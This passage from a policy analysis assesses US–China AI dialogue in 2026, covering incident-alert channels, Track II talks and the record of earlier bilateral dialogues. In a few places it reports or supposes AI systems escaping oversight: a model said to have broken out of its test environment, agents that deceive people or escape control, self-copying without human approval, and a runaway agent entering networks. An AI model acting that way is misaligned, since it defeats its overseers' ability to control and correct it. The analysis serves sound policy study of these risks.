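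A useful message would say which system is involved, what it has done, whether it is still running and how to block it. Karson and Koh recommend a shared template that leaves out accusations and intelligence. The message then has to reach someone who can judge it quickly. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link, the existing line between the two armed forces, require 48 hours' notice, and the agent could do most of its damage in that time.

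The Chinese side also has to reply. At the least, it should confirm receipt, ask for missing facts and say what it is doing, so that the Americans don't mistake its emergency measures for retaliation. The two sides should agree in advance on how quickly to reply.

| Part of the channel | What the 2026 announcements settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Either government can send a warning; Bessent expects each to report on its own models | Which office sends it, and how companies inform that office |
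| Trigger | An "AI incident" or "SI incident", which Bessent limits to serious ones | The threshold, and who decides whether an event meets it |
| Content | Nothing | What facts to include, and in what form |
| Technical reader | Nothing | Who reads the warning, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Reply | Nothing | How soon to answer, and what help to offer |

Prescott wrote at the end of September that the channel might be no more than Bessent and He agreeing to pick up their phones. Prescott also cited a *WIRED* report that a more formal version lacked Trump's approval and China's explicit agreement. Beijing did agree in its own September statement to establish a channel, but what exactly it agreed to remains unclear.

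Chinese officials have their own reasons to want such a channel. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They argue that Beijing is less likely to demand concessions for taking part if both governments see a similar danger.

Admitting one's own failure is embarrassing, so a warning that does so is more credible than a general assurance of good behaviour. But a government could attack deliberately and then use the channel to claim the attack was a malfunction. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, although that doesn't help when the government receiving the warning can't tell whether an act was hostile.

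The cargo ship case shows a different gap, because American commanders didn't know their report was wrong and so had no incident to announce. Quickly asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped, though the commanders would have had reason to doubt the answer. If troops had boarded the ship, a prompt admission that an AI error was to blame might have calmed the reaction. An incident channel should therefore carry questions as well as alerts. It also needs to connect to the armed forces, perhaps through the separate memorandum on military crisis communications that the presidents agreed to sign.

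Some earlier proposals were broader. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline covering both civilian and military systems. China could use it, for example, to warn the US that another country's AI was trying to reach critical infrastructure. If each government reports only on its own models, no one is responsible for sending that warning. Ruhl also suggested advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, modelled on a 1971 US–Soviet agreement that included warnings of planned missile launches.

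### The argument that the meetings are only ceremony

Presidents need something to announce at a summit, and an AI dialogue suits them because it sounds serious, takes little effort and binds nobody. They can then point to it whenever someone asks what they are doing about AI, and the demand for stronger measures fades. Officials postpone the details to a later meeting, then spend it on tariffs and farm exports. Meanwhile the models become more capable. When a crisis comes, nobody answers the call, just as the Chinese military left the Defense Telephone Link unanswered during the 2023 spy balloon incident. An empty dialogue could be worse than none, because without it people would at least know that nobody was dealing with the problem.

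Prescott comes close to this view. He writes that the September summit will be remembered as a "fatal blunder" if a more harmful AI incident occurs before governments take meaningful action. He says Washington, Beijing and the industry "collectively chose ceremony over action". Trump had invited AI executives to a state dinner with Xi, but not to negotiate safeguards. In the same week, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of its test environment.

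Later events mostly support him. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and Ng reports that an agricultural working group will follow. Neither government has announced a comparable AI meeting since September. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would work.

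But an empty dialogue is worse than none only if it displaces a stronger policy, and it is hard to find one in Washington. Trump had rejected AI regulation at the United Nations before he and Xi agreed on the forum. Prescott himself thinks that some understanding with China, even one based on parallel steps, could reduce the risk. He complains that the presidents didn't seriously seek one.

Even a meeting that settles nothing can be useful. Officials preparing for it have to ask their own agencies and companies what they know. Afterwards, the officials know whom to call, and they can cite the presidents' agreement when they ask for staff and money.

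Simple arrangements can also become useful years later. According to Ruhl, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, used it during the Six Day War, and built on it in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The United States and China added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008, and American officials reportedly used it in 2020 to assure their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming. This evidence is limited, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without the lines. The Washington–Moscow hotline also followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments into taking communication seriously.

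A meeting without substance can't do much to change what each government believes about the other's plans, because a government that planned to rush AI development would attend too. The governments also can't share a test without describing it, or get a warning to an expert if nobody has appointed one. Prescott's verdict is therefore a fair judgement of what the September summit produced, but a less convincing reason to stop talking, since the missing parts of the channel would take little to set up and need no treaty. Karson and Koh recommend regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working. With a monthly test message, the two governments could find out whether anyone answers before they had an emergency to report.

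## Whether repeated dialogue changes how officials understand AI risk

Supporters of regular talks argue that officials who meet repeatedly come to see the danger in similar ways, and that this shared view outlasts any joint statement. In the game where each side chooses between testing and rushing, a shared fear of losing control of AI would lower the payoff from rushing alone.

Repeated dialogue could change how officials understand AI risk in several ways. An official might learn a new fact, such as how a Chinese model behaved in a safety test. The two delegations might agree on terms, so that "loss of control" means the same thing in English and Chinese. People who know each other can ask blunt questions that would be awkward in a formal session. Experts who have met for years outside government sometimes go on to advise their governments. The official AI talks are too new to provide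 much evidence of any of these effects, but arms control talks have a longer record.

### Scientists and the nuclear arms race

The political scientist Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) studies the influence of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. Peter Haas's *Introduction* to the same journal issue explains that governments listen to such experts because, when a problem is complex and uncertain, leaders' view of their country's interests can depend on how specialists describe the problem.

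Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had only theories about how one might start. American scientists and strategists argued that each side was safest when neither could attack without being destroyed in return, and that a good missile defence could therefore make war more likely. The US government based its negotiating position on these ideas, and Soviet officials gradually accepted them. The two governments then wrote them into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences.

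In Adler's account, the American experts had to win over their own government first, and most senior officers found the theories odd. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote that a study for the US government had convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. He reached this view before any Soviet official had to agree. Leaders today also depend on theories about a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and the two governments will have little to pass on to each other in an AI dialogue if the experts on each side have not persuaded their own officials.

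Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how scientists and physicians from both blocs influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to the early post-Soviet years. According to a review in Physics Today, US and Soviet officials tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Some scientists still gained access to top leaders. Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, recalls that an exchange of letters with Soviet scientists led to a series of visits to discuss arms control. One Soviet participant, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985.

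The sequence supports Evangelista's argument, but much of it depended on luck. The Communist Party picked Velikhov for the trip and then picked Gorbachev as its leader, and under a different leader the same visits might have changed little. Many observers still consider the activists' influence negligible and credit Ronald Reagan alone with ending the Cold War.

### What Johnston found among Chinese diplomats

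Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2007) is the most careful study of Chinese officials. It examines whether Chinese diplomats in four arms control and security bodies between 1980 and 2000 copied others, went along to gain status or avoid disapproval, or were actually persuaded. Johnston concludes that contact in these bodies led Chinese officials to accept commitments that constrained China more.

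In an earlier chapter (2003), Johnston set out how to recognise persuasion. The setting has to favour it, participants' arguments have to move toward the group's, their behaviour has to change afterwards in the same direction, and all this has to happen without anyone paying or threatening them. He applied these criteria to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum led by Southeast Asian states.

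Before China joined the forum in 1994, its officials saw little use in such forums and feared that the United States or Japan would dominate them. A senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that China had not even known its own interests on many of the forum's subjects, because it had never had to research them. In November 1996 Shi Chunlai, a former ambassador, used the forum's central term, "common security", the idea that countries become safer by reassuring each other. A year later an official Chinese paper described security as "win-win", and in December 1997 the foreign minister endorsed the new concept.

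Johnston then asked whether Chinese officials were sincere in using this language. If they had adopted it to undermine American alliances, those who used it most should have been the alliances' strongest opponents. But they were mostly Foreign Ministry specialists and relatively pro-American analysts, while the strongest critics of the US–Japan alliance were in the armed forces. A senior Canadian official also said that Chinese delegates had apparently not reported to Beijing that other countries saw Europe's more intrusive security conference as a possible model, which was a sensitive point. If the delegates were only being polite, they would have had no reason to protect the forum from their own superiors.

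The effect had limits. At a 1997 meeting in Beijing, with many military observers present, the same diplomats stuck to a proposal they had earlier suggested they might drop. Johnston called his evidence of a deeper change of mind indirect. Reviewing the book in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Olson (2012) added that the interviews were anonymous and that it is hard to prove that social contact caused the policy change.

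*Transcending rationalism and constructivism* (He and Feng, 2014) compares the beliefs of three generations of Chinese leaders. It concludes that the leaders changed their view of the outside world and of what they could achieve in multilateral bodies, but not their beliefs about which strategies work. If the same happens with AI, Chinese officials could come to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and still believe that catching up with the United States is the way to be safe.

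Johnston also expected persuasion to work best in small groups where officials discuss problems instead of dividing up gains and have some freedom from their superiors. The SI Dialogue is small, but it fails the other two conditions because Bessent and He Lifeng also bargain over tariffs and their presidents follow the results closely. A working group of model testers would be a better place to change minds, though its members would then have to convince their ministers.

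### Seven years of unofficial talks on AI

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in Brookings' podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore ideas that might suit both governments, and that either government can disown the results. Officials rarely have time for what he calls "100-hour dialogues" or long studies, so they rely on outsiders for some of that work. He says the exchange rests on mutual interest, not trust. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress is uneven, with several rounds seeming to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot.

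Supporters of the dialogue credit it with official results. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that it helped prepare the Geneva meeting of May 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted a claim that without Track II talks between AI experts, AI would probably not have been among the seven deliverables of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit.

Five years of Track II meetings prepared the two governments poorly, if at all, for the Geneva meeting. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

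The membership of these groups may be part of the reason. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in AI Track II talks have been foreign policy and military people, with few technical experts. An exception is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023 and bring together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. This agreement shows that the scientists' views converged, but it is weaker evidence about officials, who did not have to adopt any of it.

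Even regular participants do not always mean the same thing by the same terms. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, gives a first-hand account of Track II meetings where the two sides understood "AI safety" very differently. The Chinese talked mainly about existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about catastrophic misuse and AI agents that might deceive people or escape control. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns that agreed words such as "secure" and "controllable" can hide such differences, because they may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners.

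Chinese practice has changed more than this suggests. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. MacCarthy and Schonander, citing Sheehan, point to new guidance in which an important Chinese technical committee publicly and realistically assesses the weaknesses of Chinese models. Singer concludes that recognition of extreme risks is "no longer one-sided".

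But neither example shows that dialogue was the cause. Chinese researchers read the same papers as American researchers and build models that increasingly have the same dangerous abilities. Dialogue may have helped some of them see the problem earlier or copy a useful method, but showing that would require tracing a particular test or passage of guidance to a particular exchange.

### Whether Claude Mythos did what dialogue had not

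In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find weaknesses in software and, according to reports cited by Geopolitechs, quickly turn them into working attacks. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May. Geopolitechs argues that Mythos was a major reason AI was on the agenda, and compares it to the Chernobyl disaster, which led governments to agree on rules for reporting nuclear accidents.

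The timing supports this explanation. Track II meetings continued throughout the two years without official talks, yet for most of Trump's first year back in office his administration showed little interest in reviving the official talks, so something else must have changed in spring 2026. Mythos also alarmed governments that had no part in the US–China dialogues. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, for example, asked the boards of critical infrastructure companies to reassess the threat from AI.

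Mythos also gave Washington a self-interested reason to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the administration began considering a government review of new models before release. As Geopolitechs points out, such a review would let Chinese companies catch up unless Beijing did something similar, and Chinese releases could undo any American restriction. Officials could reach both conclusions without meeting their Chinese counterparts.

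On the Chinese side, an essay from May 2026 mentions both possible influences. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, to argue that AI risks had become a global issue. The think tank gave the model Mythos as a concrete example.

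Mythos explains why governments wanted to talk in 2026 better than it explains their choice of topic. Washington could have responded to it only by tightening chip controls. Instead, in September, American officials proposed an incident alert system, which experts on both sides had been recommending. One of those experts, Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had called for incident communication in May. The overlap doesn't prove that American officials got the idea from Track II, since Ruhl had proposed a hotline in 2024 and the cargo ship episode made the need obvious. But it fits Adler's account, in which experts develop ideas that governments take up when they need them. Years of quiet meetings may be valuable because they give officials a workable proposal to use when a frightening model appears.

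### What Americans have learned

Olson criticizes Johnston's book for examining how foreigners changed Chinese officials but not how Chinese officials changed foreigners. Discussions of AI often have the same gap, although Americans have plenty to learn. In the Track II meetings that Geopolitechs describes, Chinese experts asked why Washington claimed to lead on AI safety when China had rules involving many agencies and the United States had no general federal AI law. The Americans replied that California had passed a law on frontier AI and that existing consumer protection rules also applied. Each side had to explain its system to people who knew enough to object, and the author was impressed by how well some Americans understood Chinese policy.

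This knowledge is more useful if it reaches people in government. Hass, who helped run a state visit by Xi, now says both sides must agree on the agenda before they meet, a lesson from the failure in Geneva. Dialogue can also reveal what Beijing's published rules leave out, such as which ones officials enforce.

### Reasons to doubt that the learning lasts or matters

Governments can lose what officials learn from dialogue when those officials leave. When the US presidency changed hands in January 2025, the political appointees who had handled the Geneva talks left, and the economic officials who now lead the dialogue had to start again. Experts outside government can preserve some of the knowledge, and some later return to office, but a new administration may not consult them. Geopolitechs reports a related concern among many Chinese observers, who doubt that any American commitment will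 survive a change in domestic politics.

Participants also select themselves. People who spend their own time on AI safety meetings usually believe in the danger already, so their agreement is weak evidence that meetings change minds. In a small survey by Kimmel, former officials were more doubtful than Track II participants that government talks would make progress. Johnston's evidence is stronger on this point because he followed a government that started out sceptical.

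Even a real understanding of AI risk may not make a government more willing to hold back. An official who learns exactly what Mythos can do might decide their own country needs such a model as soon as possible. Some Chinese observers believe Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Someone with that view could accept every technical point an American makes and still see the proposed safeguard as a way to keep China behind. Learning about AI risk reduces the temptation to rush only when officials learn about dangers to the country that builds the model, such as loss of control, and not just the harm the model could do to others.

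### How to tell learning from polite repetition

The three explanations predict different things.

| | Polite repetition | Reaction to a new model | Learning through dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the change comes | Around summits | Soon after the model appears, with or without meetings | After exchanges on that subject, including in quiet periods |
| Who changes first | Spokespeople | Any agency exposed to the threat | The people and agencies that took part |
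| What officials say at home | Nothing new | The new threat, in their own terms | Arguments and methods from the meetings |
| What happens when it becomes costly | They drop it | They keep it while the fear lasts | They defend it against colleagues |

The strongest evidence is what officials say at home, where they have no foreigners to impress. It is also the hardest to obtain, and Johnston needed years of interviews to find the little he had. Public documents can help in the meantime. If a Chinese standard required Chinese developers to run a test that American officials had described at an earlier session, that would be much better evidence than another speech about human control. Researchers would still have to check that the developers had not found the test in a published paper.

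The two governments could also test this themselves. Before a session, each delegation would separately decide which of the same 20 invented incidents deserve a warning to the other side, then repeat the exercise with new cases a year later. If they agreed on 11 cases the first time and 17 the second, their understanding of a "serious incident" would probably have moved closer together, especially if colleagues who had not attended the talks showed no such change. The first round would have to take place before one of the next sessions, while the dialogue has had little chance to influence anyone.

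## How earlier US–China dialogues on other subjects performed

The United States and China have held talks for decades on trade, military accidents, drugs and nuclear weapons. Those talks provide a rough guide to how likely the SI Dialogue is to do what the governments promise and how long it might last.

### The Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 2009–2016

The largest of these efforts, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), brought cabinet members from both countries together once a year. It grew out of an economic dialogue that Henry Paulson, then US Treasury Secretary, had started in 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), Paulson thought American dealings with China had sunk into "perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges". Chinese ministries often lacked the authority to change anything alone, so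 he wanted senior officials from both governments to meet together. The Obama administration added a security track under the Secretary of State in 2009. About 400 Chinese officials attended the seventh round, in June 2015.

The fullest defence of the S&ED is *Engagement Revisited*, an audit by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy and the American Friends Service Committee, two American non-profits that favour diplomacy. Its leaders explained their method in The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED* (2021). Six researchers divided up more than 900 outcomes from the official fact sheets for 2010 to 2016. They checked whether each outcome contained a commitment, whether it was measurable, and whether public documents showed progress. They also interviewed officials who had worked on the dialogue. Daniel Jasper, who co-led the audit, concluded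 that China had kept "the vast majority" of its commitments, according to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021).

The audit's best examples are small and technical. In 2009, American officials who feared that a US satellite might hit a Chinese one had only a fax number for contacting their Chinese counterparts. The two sides later set up a real-time email link. They worked together to convert nuclear plants, first in China and then mostly in Africa, from weapons-grade uranium to a safer fuel. A joint clean energy research centre produced 44 significant results between 2011 and 2015. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the Americans supplied technical expertise and the Chinese set up containment centres.

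"The vast majority" needs some caution, because the researchers found no public evidence either way on many commitments, and some promises were too vague to break, such as one to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region. A government can also keep nearly all its promises by promising only what it already intends to do. Jasper accepts that the audit cannot prove that the dialogue caused the results, but he argues that even where China would have acted anyway, Americans helped shape the outcome, for example by commenting on draft laws. Susan Thornton, who oversaw the audit, had worked on the S&ED as a diplomat, which gave her inside knowledge but also a reason to think well of it. Another of the researchers, Tiffany Barron, acknowledged that China had not complied in some areas (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2021).

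The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the US government kept poor track of the results of these dialogues. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2014) counted 298 Chinese trade and investment commitments from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), its predecessor and an older trade commission. US agencies could identify only one that used a measure such as exports or sales. GAO also examined ten software commitments closely and could not clearly establish what had happened to most of them.

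Negotiations over a US–China investment treaty show how a dialogue can keep producing announcements without producing an agreement. The two governments began negotiating in 2008, then put the talks on hold until 2012. In 2013 China committed to a "high-standard" treaty, and in 2014 the two sides aimed to agree on the main text by the end of the year. They missed that target, promised in 2015 to exchange better offers by September, and never concluded the treaty. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which argued that ceremony had overwhelmed substance and that pressure for short-term deliverables was crowding out long-term cooperation. The economist Stephen Roach described one round as speeches and "tightly scripted talking points".

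The critics and the audit can both be right, because the critics mostly looked at the headline economic promises, while the audit's strongest evidence comes from little-noticed technical projects. The S&ED seems to have been a poor way to settle large disputes but a fairly good way to put specialists in touch with each other.

In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the Strategic and Economic Dialogue with four separate dialogues. By October 2018 each had met only once, according to The Diplomat (2018). In March 2018 David Malpass, a senior Treasury official, said he had "discontinued" the economic dialogue because China was no longer moving toward an open market, according to Business Standard. He took the remark back within hours, but the Treasury would not say whether the dialogue still existed, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. official*.

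### Military meetings and the Defense Telephone Link

In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the plane's 24 American crew members for 11 days. Officers have since used the meetings to review dangerous encounters, but they have no authority to settle the underlying dispute over whether American forces may carry out surveillance so close to China's coast.

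To use the Defense Telephone Link, one government asks the other for an encrypted phone or video call between senior officials. The other side has 48 hours or more to respond, though the agreement doesn't prevent the officials from talking immediately.

Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports American officials' experiences with crisis calls to China. In March 2009, the US called after Chinese vessels surrounded one of its surveillance ships in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," said Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time. It took about 24 hours for officials from the two militaries to speak.

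In February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours the Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). The Chinese Defence Ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. People often describe the call as unanswered, a problem that more staff or better equipment can fix, but neither would have prevented a refusal.

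David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to ask their leaders, and then nothing happened. This weakens the case for testing an AI incident channel with a monthly message, which would show that somebody is on duty but not whether that person may speak to Americans in a crisis.

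Chinese leaders are wary of hotlines partly because their system relies on collective political decisions and leaves a general little room to improvise with an American counterpart. They also suspect that Washington wants hotlines so that it can provoke China and then talk its way out of the consequences. An American warning that a runaway AI agent had entered a Chinese network could raise the same suspicion.

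Relations between the US and Chinese armed forces have improved in 2026. In September they agreed to conclude their crisis memorandum "as soon as possible", in the words of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed additional channels, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither that account nor the Chinese one in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) mentions a signature on the memorandum.

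### Cooperation against fentanyl

The United States wants China to stop its chemical companies from supplying fentanyl makers. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. The two countries set up a system for exchanging drug intelligence in 2002. In 2019, after Washington asked it to, China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control. Traffickers adapted by shipping precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to gangs in Mexico. Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022 and restored it when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023.

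In November 2025, China put export controls on 13 precursors bound for North America as Washington halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China added three more in May 2026. So this progress was part of a bargain, unlike the exchange of safety methods that Sheehan recommends for AI.

Two cases show what counternarcotics cooperation involves in practice. In May 2026 American investigators gave their Chinese counterparts information about two Chinese nationals. Chinese police linked it to an open case and in August arrested 21 people in Hebei province and elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The case involved chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids that dealers supplied to inmates of American prisons, and had nothing to do with fentanyl. Also in August 2026, a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son after a 2023 tip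 from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) doesn't give the month of the tip. Cooperation was officially suspended for most of 2023, so either the tip came in the last few weeks of the year or some contact between police forces had survived the suspension.

These accounts come from Chinese state media, and arrests don't show whether less fentanyl reached the United States. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, found no notable news on fentanyl from the May summit. Still, leads from American agencies sent people in China to prison, and few of the other dialogues produced results that can be traced so clearly.

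### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 Trump signed an agreement with China to pause the two countries' trade war. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. According to The Wire China (2022), that made $502.4 billion in total, and China bought $288.8 billion, or 57%. This was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

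Chad Bown, in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), partly blames the pandemic and recession for China's failure to buy the promised goods, and concludes that governments shouldn't make deals that an unexpected event can wreck. But he told The Diplomat (2022) that the target had been unrealistic from the start. He also estimates that US exports to China would have been 19% higher with neither the trade war nor the deal, according to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*. Farm goods did best, at 83% of the commitment, according to Mullen's *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*.

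Few promises between governments are easier to check, because both countries publish trade figures. Within weeks of the deadline, Bown could show that China had missed the target. That knowledge did not lead China to make the purchases. The agreement allowed Washington to respond to a breach with tariffs, but Washington already had tariffs on most Chinese goods, and the Biden administration, which inherited the deal, did not use that power.

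Trump returned from Beijing in May 2026 with new Chinese purchase pledges, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods through 2028, according to Harding. These pledges are narrower than the 2020 promise. Whether China keeps them will be an early sign of how well agreements hold between the economic teams that now run the AI dialogue.

### Nuclear arms control talks

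American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first arms control talks in almost five years. The American officials wanted to learn more about China's growing nuclear arsenal and proposed ways to reduce the risk of war, but later complained that China had not given a substantive reply. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said it had suspended discussion of a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

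Taiwan may have been only part of the reason. McGuire notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. A government that held this view and had fewer warheads than its rival had little to gain from a second round. Beijing could also worry that AI talks would protect the US lead in AI.

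Yet Biden and Xi reached their Lima understanding on nuclear weapons only four months after the suspension. The presidents could make a simple promise while their arms control officials weren't meeting, but more detailed work, such as comparing forces or giving notice of missile tests, depended on those officials.

Nuclear talks are now returning in another form. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. After talks in Shenzhen with Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin, Trump said an agreement to limit nuclear weapons would be hard to reach, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). The three countries plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms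 Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Why the talks broke down or went unused

Crises unrelated to the dialogues did them the most damage. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three military channels, including the maritime consultations. It also suspended cooperation on drugs, other cross-border crime, illegal migration and climate. Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume a range of dialogues, but less than three months later a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States, and Washington called off its Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin did not hold talks with a Chinese defence minister again until April 2024 (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

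China suspends talks partly as a tactic. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Beijing wins concessions by offering dialogue and threatening to withdraw from it. This works only if Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does. An American president who presents the AI dialogue as a personal achievement therefore gives Beijing something valuable to take away the next time the United States sells arms to Taiwan. The tactic hurts China more if its officials depend on the channel, for instance to learn that an American model has escaped its developer's control.

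The Defense Telephone Link stayed in place but was of little use in a crisis. Loose wording caused other failures. The two governments' 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-theft depended on each hacker's "intent", which, as Kimmel points out, neither side trusted the other to judge. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue's vaguer promises had the same weakness. The Phase One trade deal was precisely worded and still failed, so clear terms help only when the target is realistic and missing it has consequences.

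Changes of government in Washington ended the S&ED and some of the projects that grew out of it. In 2016, for example, the two countries agreed to help build a disease control centre for Africa. The Trump administration pulled out over concerns about how China would use Africans' health data, and China went ahead without the United States. A new American president will take office by January 2029 and could end the AI dialogue in the same way.

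### What the better cases had in common

The satellite link, the reactor conversions and the joint drug cases each dealt with a narrow problem that specialists could describe to each other. Each side also had its own reason to want the result. Debris from a collision in orbit threatens everyone's satellites, and Chinese police were already investigating the suspects in Hebei when the American tip arrived. In both countries, most of the people doing the work came from technical agencies or the police. Either side could also easily check whether the other had taken the next step, such as answering an email.

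A domestic interest on both sides looks like the most important of these features. Compliance with the Phase One trade deal was easy to check, but the deal offered China little except relief from further tariffs, and it failed. Cooperation on fentanyl was weakest where the interest was one-sided, since the drug kills far more Americans than Chinese.

Narrow projects may still need support from national leaders. Thornton recalls an American official who wanted to discuss a marine protected area off Antarctica but couldn't find anyone in Beijing willing to talk. The S&ED gave the Americans access to the Chinese coast guard, which had a say in the decision, and the two sides made progress. Thornton doubts that the Chinese official they met would have felt safe talking to them without the leaders' endorsement. If Thornton is right, critics who wanted to replace the S&ED with a few technical groups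 might have lost some of the contacts they valued.

Technical agencies are also limited by the laws their own legislatures pass. Jasper heard that during joint health training in Africa, the Americans had to ask Chinese officials to leave the room because a 1961 US law restricted aid to communist countries.

In Kimmel's survey, the seven former officials gave only two of twelve possible subjects for AI talks better than even odds of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The software work resembles the satellite link because both countries run the same software and engineers can tell whether a fix works.

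### How far the record can guide expectations

| Case | What the governments promised | What followed | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 2009–2016 | Broad cooperation and an investment treaty | Useful technical projects, but no treaty | The Trump administration replaced it in 2017 |
| Maritime consultations, since 1998 | Regular meetings on military safety | Meetings, but also a fatal collision in 2001 | China cancelled them in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
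| Defense Telephone Link, since 2008 | A way for senior officials to talk in a crisis | Chinese staff answered tests; China declined the 2023 balloon call | It still exists |
| Counternarcotics cooperation, since 2002 | Shared intelligence and controls on chemicals | Joint cases and 16 more precursors under control; unclear effect on supply | China suspended it from August 2022 to November 2023 |
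| Phase One trade deal, 2020–2021 | $502.4 billion in Chinese purchases | $288.8 billion | The purchase period ended |
| Nuclear arms control talks, November 2023 | Further discussion | One meeting | China suspended them in July 2024 |

None of the six dialogues fully achieved its purpose. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) and counternarcotics cooperation produced identifiable results. China suspended three of the six at least once over Taiwan.

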